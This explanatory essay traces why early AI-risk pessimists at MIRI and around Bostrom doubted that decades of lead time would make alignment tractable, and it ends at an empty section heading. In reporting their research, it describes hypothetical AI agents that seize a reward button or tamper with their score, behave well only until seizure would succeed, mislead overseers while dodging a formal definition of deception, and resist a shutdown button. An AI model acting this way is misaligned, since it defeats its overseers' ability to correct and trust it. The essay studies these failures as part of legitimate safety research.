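# Why early AI risk pessimists denied that decades of lead time would make alignment tractable

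## Who the early pessimists were and what they said about time

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Between about 2000 and 2017, a small group of writers, called the early pessimists here, held that advanced AI would probably end in catastrophe unless someone solved that problem first. They were mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and around the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Oxford. They mostly did not think advanced AI was close, which many critics missed. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Brundage (2015) criticized opinion pieces that tried to debunk the worry by citing the limits of the AI of the day. Brundage understood Bostrom to mean that decades or more might remain, but that the problem was big enough to need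 serious work anyway. The early pessimists doubted that the decades would be enough.

### The vocabulary

Older texts call alignment "Friendly AI" or "the control problem". In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, an online discussion from shortly before Bostrom's book came out, one participant objected to the term "control" because it would lead people to group the problem with engineering tasks such as aircraft flight control, and so to overestimate how well work on it scales with money and staff. The participant thought most of the difficulty was philosophical.

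Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A fast takeoff is a rise from AGI to superintelligence within days to months. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines smart enough to improve themselves would find further improvements once they had done so.

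Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two opposing effects on how fast an AI could improve itself. Each gain makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest gains are found first, which leaves harder ones for later. They expected the first effect to dominate, partly because humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilisation and probably nowhere near the best possible, and partly because there might be a surplus of hardware by the time anyone wrote the software. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which they later collected in a book. Bostrom was more cautious than Yudkowsky and allowed that a slow takeoff might happen.

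Takeoff speed affects how useful lead time is. Lead time here means the calendar years until AI is dangerous enough to require a solution. If takeoff is fast, nearly all of those years pass before anyone has a dangerous system to study.

### The people

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and its original purpose was to build a Friendly, self-improving AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for greater-than-human intelligence and thought 2005 would be better. Within the next three years, he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and he began to see an early arrival as a danger.

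Anna Salamon worked on MIRI's case for taking AI risk seriously and wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015. Nate Soares succeeded him and ran MIRI until 2023. Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his book brought the argument to readers who had never heard of MIRI.

"Pessimist" is an imprecise label for the early writers. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their 2010 paper that their job was not to predict whether AI would go well or badly, since a fixed outcome would leave nothing to do. The discussion about MIRI's prospects began because Yudkowsky had been giving the institute a medium chance of success. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues against his later view that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone, which is harsher than the view he held in 2010 or 2013. The early writers all believed that a good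 outcome required solving a hard problem beforehand, and that nobody was on course to solve it.

### The dates they worked with

The first predicted dates were early, and many were wrong. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky that put the singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, in 2021. In 1997 Bostrom called superintelligence plausible within the first third of the twenty-first century, though in 2008 he added that he gave this no more than an even chance. Yudkowsky's *Re: When Singularity?* (2002) gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. His correspondent had found a year-old guess of 2008 to 2025.

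By the end of that decade the ranges were much wider. In a 2009 conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that self-improving AI would come in the next one to ten decades. Aaronson found a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in their essay on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, claimed only a "significant probability" of human-level AI before the century's end.

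Muehlhauser stated the position most exactly in *When Will AI Be Created?*, published by MIRI in 2013. He wrote that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. He argued that the evidence was too poor to justify such confidence, because AI forecasters get no feedback to learn from, hardware trends do not show when the software will exist, and a war or a breakthrough in neuroscience could shift the date by decades.

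The record of past forecasts supported him. Using a database the institute had commissioned, Armstrong and Sotala found expert predictions hard to tell apart from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cleaned up the same collection and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people who predict earlier dates are more eager to announce them.

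Bostrom relied on a survey that he and Müller sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and how the development would turn out for humanity.

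| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 8% |
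| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 18% |

Of the two medians that people usually quote, 2040 is therefore the figure for all respondents and 2050 is the figure for the most-cited authors. The 2040 median comes from a sympathetic sample, since 115 of the 170 replies were from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. The 2050 median is based on 29 people. Both groups of technical researchers also put the chance of a very quick step to superintelligence at one in twenty, so the survey supports the pessimists much better on arrival dates than on takeoff.

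Bostrom used these numbers loosely. In a summary that Brundage quotes, he gave human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He thought the respondents had assigned too little probability to late arrival, and that a 10% chance of human-level AI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. Within MIRI, Carl Shulman's recent guesses averaged 2083.

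As an institution, MIRI gave no date. The web version of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states, "We do not forecast any particular time when such AI will be developed." Yudkowsky still declined to give a date in his 2017 essay on why AI would have no fire alarm.

This history counts against Yudkowsky as a forecaster, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls his record "at best fairly mixed". It weakens the argument about lead time less, because that argument is about what would follow if decades were available.

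### What exactly they denied

Yudkowsky gave his plainest answer in 2013, in an online exchange about whether faster economic growth was good news. He suspected it was not, because growth speeds up AI research and he thought Friendly AI needed more sequential work than unfriendly AI. Faster growth would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI. He wrote that he would prefer a world with a 2055 deadline to one with a 2035 deadline. When a critic replied that the argument depended on AI arriving soon, Yudkowsky did not see why it should. He answered that eighty years would certainly be good news but "would not make me relax", and that there was no obvious threshold past which the time became sufficient.

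He argued that no one was justified in concluding that eighty years would be enough, but he did not say that time was useless or that eighty years would be too little.

Yudkowsky's line about not relaxing makes him seem more indifferent to dates than he was. At about the same time, on learning that Shulman's median fell near the end of the century, he wrote that if he believed it he would breathe "a huge sigh of relief", put most of his effort into launching an organisation to teach rational thinking, and write on Friendly AI mainly for his successors. The two remarks are just about compatible. A distant deadline would have improved the odds, and it would have changed how he spent his working life, because the benefits of training better people build up over decades. But he still would not have known how long the problem would take to solve.

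Some of the confusion comes from the word "time", which covers at least three quantities. Calendar years are what a forecast of AGI supplies. Researcher-years are calendar years multiplied by the number of people at work, and they grow when a field grows. Then there is the longest chain of dependent steps: the sequence in which each result must exist before anyone can start on the next. If a problem needs *W* researcher-years in total, *n* people work on it, and the longest chain takes *D* years, then

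calendar years needed ≥ max(*W*/*n*, *D*).

In an invented case where *W* is 500 and *D* is 40, ten people would need at least 50 years. A hundred people could do the work in five years if not for the chain, which would still take 40, and a thousand people would be no faster. Hiring lowers only the first term, so no field, however large, could solve this problem by a deadline 30 years away.

Nobody knew *W* or *D* for alignment. A reply on MIRI's behalf in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* called it "probably a highly serial time-sensitive task", which amounts to a guess that *D* is large. One of MIRI's own research fellows disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs only slightly beyond human ability, running 1,200 times faster, could do it in less than a month. This objection is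 better than the usual one about hiring, because a month at that speed contains a hundred years of consecutive thought, so fast AI workers would finish even serial work in much less calendar time. The reply was that such systems might be much better at improving AI capabilities than at the philosophical part of AI safety, and that human supervisors could hardly keep up with them.

### The argument in premises

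A problem is tractable, in the sense that matters here, when the effort people will in fact make is likely to solve it in time. The early pessimists never set out their case about lead time as a single proof, but it comes to this:

1. Decades of lead time make alignment tractable only if researchers know what to work on.
2. They do so only if the work, including its longest chain of dependent steps, fits into those decades.
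3. They do so only if enough people actually do the work.
4. They do so only if errors show up while someone can still correct them.
5. Nobody can count on any of these four conditions.
6. Therefore nobody can count on decades of lead time to make alignment tractable.

The conclusion is about what we may rely on, as is Yudkowsky's remark about the eighty years. The stronger conclusion, that alignment will probably not be solved in time, requires the fifth premise to be a claim about probabilities. One could try to get such a claim by multiplying. If four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four would hold is only about 24%.

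Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust that sum. In the exchange about economic growth, he complained of an "unpacking fallacy": anyone can make an event look improbable, even a moon landing, by splitting one route to it into many necessary steps, treating the steps as independent and leaving out the other routes. He was defending his own view against a critic who had done this, but the warning applies just as well to a list of things that must go right for alignment. The four conditions are not independent. A clear research problem attracts researchers, and researchers in a confused field can learn from a visible error what their problem is. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted in 2010 that it would get easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came nearer.

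The dependence can also weaken the optimist's case. If nobody can say what the problem is, a new researcher has nothing definite to start on, and nobody can estimate how many successive steps the work will take. Much therefore depends on the first condition.

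## Why they called alignment an unsolved conceptual problem

The early pessimists thought nobody had yet defined the key concepts in alignment precisely enough for the problem to have an answer. Mathematicians before the 1930s had a similar difficulty when they asked which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. The question had no answer until Alan Turing and Alonzo Church defined a mechanical procedure precisely. The engineers of a half-built bridge don't have this difficulty, because they know what load it must carry, what work remains and roughly how long that work will take.

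MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a November 2013 post, uses causation as an example of how a philosophical question can become mathematics and then engineering. Philosophers argued for centuries about how to learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others proved that one can sometimes infer causes from observations alone, using networks of variables with probabilities attached. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. According to the post, each sub-problem of Friendly AI lies somewhere on the same path, and by 2013 only small pieces had become mathematics.

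MIRI argued that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into working machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out, so the philosophical step worried it more. Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of learning from the 1960s, is an example. In this theory, an ideal learner considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and discards any that the evidence contradicts. Some sophisticated thinkers declared that this solved the problem of induction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the theory places the learner outside the world it is learning about, while a real AI runs on hardware inside that world. This gap is easy to miss because the mathematics is correct and looks complete.

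### Philosophy with a deadline

In most of philosophy, finding an omission like that is not urgent. The 2013 post warned that such an omission could be fatal when humanity builds the first self-improving AGI, and quoted Bostrom's term for this kind of philosophical work, "philosophy with a deadline".

Bostrom gave the reasoning in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes it at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* because he expected it to anger his colleagues. Bostrom argued that a discovery is worth only what people gain by having it earlier than they otherwise would. The first person to solve a famous problem has probably not helped the world much if somebody else would soon have solved it anyway. Superintelligent machines, or humans with enhanced minds, would be far better than present thinkers at the eternal questions, so philosophers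 could leave some of those questions to them. AI safety questions are different because, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29*, getting the answers earlier matters a lot.

Soares and Fallenstein had another objection to leaving alignment to fast AI researchers. They accepted that machines might do much of the work on the way to superintelligence. But they argued that if a highly intelligent agent has incentives to deceive its programmers, nobody can safely delegate a problem to it, including the problem of removing those incentives. Humans therefore had to develop some of the theory themselves before the deadline.

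### Could you write the program on an unlimited computer?

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares proposed a test for telling conceptual problems from merely laborious ones, which is to ask whether you could write a program to solve the problem if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. If you could, the practical version may still take decades, but you know what you are trying to approximate. Otherwise, you are probably missing an idea that faster hardware will not supply.

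Chess passes. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program perfect play. Score a finished game 1 if the player to move has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of any other position *p* is then

*v*(*p*) = the largest value of −*v*(*p′*) over all positions *p′* that one legal move can reach.

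The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A short program can apply this rule to every line of play, though no real computer could finish running it. By Soares's count, another 46 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, which it did without searching every line of play. Researchers spent those years finding shortcuts for a computation that Shannon had already defined.

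Soares thought computer vision and conversation passed too, although in 2015 both were far from solved in practice. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A computer with unlimited power could consider every program, up to some length, that might be producing the scores. It would keep the programs that fit the scores so far, favour the simpler ones, and give whatever answers they predict will score best. Marcus Hutter had described a general method of this kind, called AIXI, in 2000.

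The box has to be indestructible because the method searches only for high scores. If the computer could act on the world and the box could break, the best plan would very likely be to open the box and set the score to its maximum. An aligned system would have to do the intended task even when it could tamper with the score, and nobody knew how to write that program, however large the computer.

### The diamond example

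Soares's example of a failure is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. He asks readers to pretend they don't care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. These assumptions remove the usual difficulties about human values, but the machine still has to model the world, predict the results of each plan, and choose the plan it predicts will lead to the most diamond.

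Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an opaque program that outputs predicted observations, and no part of it is labeled "carbon". The agent could therefore predict what its cameras would show but not count the diamonds.

Suppose the programmers give it a model they can read instead, a list of atoms with their elements and bonds. The goal is then a short function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. This works until the agent finds that a model of protons, neutrons and electrons predicts its experiments better. The new model has no entries for carbon atoms. The function might now count zero diamonds in every possible future, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any plan. Or it might count something else by accident, and the agent would then make as much of that as it could. A programmer could repair the function by adding that a nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. But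 the function will need another repair when the agent moves on to quantum fields, and later perhaps one for a theory no human has thought of.

Soares and Fallenstein called this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents. They wanted a general procedure for finding the things a goal refers to in a model that changes. Humans seem to have such a procedure, since people could still recognise diamonds after physicists discovered electrons, but nobody could write it down.

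Giving a supervisor a reward button avoids the problem, because the programmers can mark the button by hand in the agent's model, and the agent then learns to do whatever gets it pressed. But a very capable agent would do best by seizing the button. If the supervisor punishes attempts to seize it, the agent has a reason to behave well only until an attempt would succeed.

Some readers who commented under Soares's essay disputed the test itself. One thought the diamond puzzle came from imagining unlimited computing power, because only a machine with endless resources could replace its everyday picture of the world with a single true model at the lowest level. In this reader's view, a real system would switch between several models at different levels of detail. Its builders would have to connect those levels to get any general intelligence at all, so ordinary AI research would probably solve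 the problem along the way. Another reader compared machine learning to computer graphics, which advances by approximation and experiment, without anyone bothering to prove that a new technique beats an old one.

Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, the hand-written rule collections of the 1970s, could have defended their methods the same way, even though they lacked concepts that Pearl and others later supplied. His critic answered that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few domains, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them nearly everywhere.

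In the same discussion, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, but he mentioned another possible reply, that the programmer had no idea because it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The builders of today's language models would have to say something close to that. Soares had written that anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing is probably not ready to design a practical version. For world-modelling, this turned out to be wrong about what people can build. That does not settle whether the test predicts what they can both build and understand, and the 2014 agenda had already warned that powerful AI might arrive long before the tools to use it safely.

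### Keeping goals stable

Yudkowsky named two obvious top problems in his 2013 exchange about economic growth. One was making the whole system keep its goals while it improves itself, and the other was loading the right goals into it. He expected both to need insight more than labour.

An AI that rewrites its own code, or builds a better AI, determines what will pursue its goals from then on. Even a small risk of corrupting those goals compounds with each rewrite. If the risk were 1% each time, for example, the goals would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred rewrites. MIRI therefore studied agents that require something close to proof before they modify themselves, much as engineers use formal logic to check autopilot software.

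Such an agent cannot simply work out everything its successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to approve the successor on general grounds, with an argument like this:

1. My successor will act only when it has proved, by the same rules of proof that I use, that the action is safe.
2. Whatever those rules prove is true.
3. So my successor's actions will be safe.

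Line 2 is the problem, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Call the system of rules T, and let φ be any statement. Löb proved that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. To derive this, logicians construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it has proved L, since checking a proof is routine. Together with the content of L, this gives a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves: if T proves L, then T proves φ.
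2. Now suppose T also contains the rule "if T proves φ, then φ". It follows that T proves: if T proves L, then φ.
3. But that statement is L. So T has proved L, and it can verify that it has.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

The same reasoning works for any statement φ. An agent that accepted line 2 for every statement could prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or that any action is safe, so its safety proofs would be worthless.

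The agent could instead build a successor that uses weaker rules, because a strong system can prove a weaker one reliable. But then each generation reasons less powerfully than its parent, and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways around the obstacle in 2013, each with an odd drawback. One used an endless series of systems, each able to trust the next, but the first system wrongly implies that standard set theory contradicts itself. The other made trust depend on an unknown number that falls by one in each generation, and it is unclear what believing in such a number would mean for an agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew that these results were about toy models.

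It was uncertain from the start whether the obstacle matters outside formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties carried over into early probabilistic logics. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that an agent which reasons with probabilities avoids Löb's theorem, though he did not show that such an agent would keep its goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched what they called basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Löb's theorem does not directly block a trained neural network either, because the network does not choose its actions by proving theorems. But people still need some grounds for trusting an AI to build a more capable one, and after twelve years of work on the simplest version of that question, researchers had only sketched basic results.

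### Loading the right goals

Someone first has to decide what the goals should be. MIRI wanted a Friendly AI to be benevolent and powerful, and to leave room for moral progress instead of reshaping the galaxy at once to suit present values, but these aims are far from a specification. In a 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who sincerely believes that communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system will make people happy, and builds an AI to bring it about. Even if the code were flawless, the result could be terrible, because the programmer could be wrong about the system's consequences, as the early communists were.

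Next, the goals have to connect to the system's picture of the world. This is hard even for the goal in the diamond example, which fits into one sentence of chemistry, and people's real goals involve ideas such as money and human flourishing. The usual proposal was to have the system learn what to value from evidence about people, but this leaves open how it should interpret the evidence and what happens if its method is faulty.

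A system with stable goals keeps whatever goals it has, including mistaken ones, so solving the problem of goal stability alone could make an error permanent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that accept correction, a property they called corrigibility, but found that the simple ways to get it fail. For example, if the designers penalise deception, the agent has a reason to find behaviour that misleads people without meeting the formal definition of deception. Nobody had even found preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button without giving it a reason to interfere with the button beforehand.

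### The 2014 agenda and what came of it

The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein divided the theory into six topics.

| Topic | What nobody could yet state precisely |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and find the objects of its goals there |
| Decision theory | What "would happen" if a program did something that it will not in fact do |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely to consider a fact that follows from what one knows but takes too long to work out |
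| Vingean reflection | How to trust a successor whose actions one cannot predict |
| Error tolerance | How to make an agent accept correction without reasons to resist or deceive |
| Value specification | How a system could reliably learn what to value |

Decision theory looks the least like engineering. Suppose two identical programs play a game, each choosing to cooperate or defect. A program scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard causal reasoning, each program treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, even though identical programs always choose alike. A better theory would account for that link, and would also have to cover a copy written in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

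Soares and Fallenstein wrote that aligning real systems would take significant effort and that, without working designs, it was "difficult if not impossible to begin most of that work in advance". In choosing these topics, they looked for problems that someone could start on at once, that few others were studying, that served alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. They were in effect conceding that, however many decades remained, most of the work could not begin until near the end, and the early years were useful mainly for theory.

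Researchers did work out some of the theory. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops formalized Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", which holds that equally rational players should cooperate because they reason alike. They designed programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will. No opponent can exploit these programs.

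The largest success was on logical uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction. They treated probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that it has many desirable properties, such as learning to give high probabilities to patterns of provable statements before it has found the proofs. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but logical uncertainty, which had failed Soares's test, now came close to passing it, about two years after the agenda listed the problem.

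MIRI itself became less hopeful. In late 2020 it reported limited progress on the newer research directions it had begun in 2017. In January 2024 it announced that it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and would now put policy and public communication first. The problem may have been as hard as the early pessimists feared, or they may have picked the wrong sub-problems. The record is consistent with both explanations.

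### Whether it was too early to start

If nobody can state a problem, it may be too early to work on it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told an interviewer that he did not work on preventing evil AI because it was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. He compared it to overpopulation on Mars. *Superintelligence 29* presented his remarks for discussion alongside Bostrom's chapter. One participant found Ng's position somewhat reasonable for technical work, but pointed out that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see, while the point at which people could start work on AI safety might pass unnoticed or come too late.

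Yudkowsky (2008) had already addressed a more careful version of the objection in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. This version grants that Friendly AI matters but holds that "we simply are not in a position to tackle" it, so anyone who tries will fail or produce pseudo-science. Yudkowsky thought this worth worrying about, but he replied that the necessary knowledge probably existed, scattered across fields from decision theory to evolutionary biology, with no curriculum to bring it together. Outstanding work in any field seems to take at least ten years of preparation. Mozart began composing at four and took another thirteen years to produce anything outstanding. People who were going to make progress on Friendly AI therefore had to start training years before anyone urgently needed them.

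He wanted multi-year grants for young researchers who were already interested, rather than a crash programme. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant, and the field would fill up with false solutions. He asked those who were sure that progress was impossible how long they had studied the problem before deciding. Even if they were right, he argued, the danger would not be delayed until science caught up, and the sensible response would be to get out of that position as fast as possible.

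The last point is sound, but it shows only that people need the knowledge and gives no reason to expect early work to produce it. Soares offered better evidence in an essay for MIRI. Turing and Church worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradox. Soares concluded that humanity is bad at predicting technology but reasonably good at laying theoretical foundations decades in advance, given enough effort. However, he picked successes as his examples, and he and Fallenstein acknowledge in their research agenda that in many cases the application came before the theory.

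If Soares was right about the history, it also supports the optimists, because it suggests that a few decades can be enough to solve a conceptual problem when capable people work on it. MIRI's research team had three members in 2015, so the conceptual argument for pessimism depended heavily on expecting that few others would join them.

Yudkowsky feared false confidence more than ignorance. He opened his 2006 draft of the chapter by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Civil engineers can say that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose designs they understand, whereas alchemists expected their recipes to produce gold without knowing why they should work. An AI developer who knows that alignment is unsolved can hold back, but one who wrongly believes it is solved has no reason to, however many years are left.

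### Whether MIRI had the right problems

Paul Christiano, the critic in the exchange about economic growth, was then a young theorist who also worked on AI safety. He objected that Yudkowsky was relying on one specific picture, in which humanity must solve a certain set of theoretical problems to reach a good outcome, and those problems resemble the ones that seemed important in 2013. Christiano suggested that there might instead be many approaches to AI, some safe and some not, and that the useful work might be to find out in advance which were safe. Or there might be two approaches, one good and one bad, and the choice between them might be a matter of luck. He gave Yudkowsky's assumption about a theory of stable goals at most an even chance.

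Yudkowsky put the odds between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (a probability of 67% to 80%) that Friendly AI contains problems that need insight and are harder to divide among many people than the work of building an unfriendly AI. He called this the main weak point in his argument.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the first four topics of MIRI's agenda. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying in the ways MIRI had described, and that it would be very worrying to build advanced AI without some account of what it was doing that gave grounds for confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide one. AIXI had been available for years, yet he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete formal description of an ideal reasoner to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Outside researchers, including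 seven computer science professors, had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and most had seen little potential in them for reducing the risk.

Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system need not understand people perfectly, because a rough grasp of human wishes is enough to know that people do not want to be killed, and a system that is roughly right will ask when it is unsure. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. He still favoured funding some work on the theory because hardly anyone else would.

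This is the most damaging objection to the conceptual premise, because Dewey accepted that the confusion was real and disputed only whether people had to resolve it first. Companies did later train their main systems on human examples and ratings. But Dewey acknowledged that an aligned system far more powerful than a human might be much harder to build from learned rules of reasoning than from formally specified ones, and that very little work existed on the question.

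Soares answered that MIRI did not expect anyone to prove an AGI safe or to write it without bugs. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought a better understanding of how an ideal agent reasons would help developers avoid such choices, even if no one theorem could be credited with preventing a particular disaster.

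Yudkowsky made the same case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but nobody has worked out the physics of orbits. The theorists study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless planet forever, because they don't understand how anything could stay up and this is the simplest case in which they can work it out. Their critics object that real rockets are nothing like cannonballs and that no proof can guarantee a safe flight, but the theorists are not planning to travel by cannonball or trying to prove that a rocket is safe.

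Newton's cannonball is a persuasive example because we know that the physics worked out. Dewey's reviewers had no such hindsight, and while people are still confused about a subject, it is hard for them to tell a toy problem that leads to the theory of orbits from one that leads nowhere.

Soares also told Dewey how he expected a safety-conscious project to fail. He thought the team was more likely to never reach AGI, or to reach a point where the system was obviously misaligned and nobody could work out how to fix it "in any reasonable amount of time", than to cause a catastrophe through a hidden flaw.

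## Whether knowing how advanced AI is built makes the problem easier

The team that Soares described to Dewey would at least have its system to study. Researchers in 2014 did not know whether the first AGI would be a theorem prover, a simulated brain or a trained network. A natural reply to the pessimists is that later researchers will know what they have to make safe, so their work will go faster, and a problem that looks hopeless thirty years ahead may look manageable three years ahead. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was a blunt version of this reply, and one of Bostrom's own colleagues worked out a better one.

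### Ord on when to do the research

In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an essay on how the value of work against existential risk depends on when people do it. He began with what he called nearsightedness, the idea that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may discover afterwards that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord didn't think she could be blamed for lacking foresight, only for leaving so much to luck when she could have waited. On this argument, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes.

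Ord then described effects that instead favour early work. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it if so, which does more good the earlier it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better management, political influence and anything else that lasts and takes little effort to maintain. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected recruitment to level off once the people most easily interested had joined, and warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

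The fourth effect is serial depth, the long chain of dependent steps that the pessimists relied on. Ord accepted this as a reason to begin some research early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from the business literature covered a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

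Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. If both figures refer to the same hour of later research, an hour of early recruiting is worth more than a hundred hours of early technical work. Ord was reasoning from the survey medians of 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, and did not derive either number from a model. He recommended spending the first decade mainly on direction, skills and growth. He still wanted a little early research, because it could show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect and keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members.

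Ord later added an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, that favours early technical work for its own sake. Nobody knows when AGI will come. If the field is growing, very little research will have been done if AGI comes early, and that is when one more year of research would have helped most. In an invented example, AGI has a 10% chance of coming early, after 100 researcher-years of work, and a 90% chance of coming late, after 10,000, and one more researcher-year is worth 1 divided by the total. A researcher-year done now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.1/100 + 0.9/10,000, or about 0.0011. One done later helps only if AGI is late, so its expected value is 0.00009. The early researcher-year is worth about twelve times as much, which is just about enough to cancel a tenfold discount for nearsightedness.

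Twelve years later, a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay, asked readers whether the movement should have spent more of the intervening decade building up money, influence and general expertise. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drained resources from whatever was making it grow.

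The essay is less comforting than it first appears, because if well-aimed research can start only when AGI is near, most of a thirty-year lead time can't be used for it and the work has to fit into the last few years. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded much the same about MIRI's agenda. Ord and MIRI disagreed about how much consecutive work would then be needed, since Ord had seen examples that needed a couple of years and MIRI feared decades.

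### Agar on where the solution will come from

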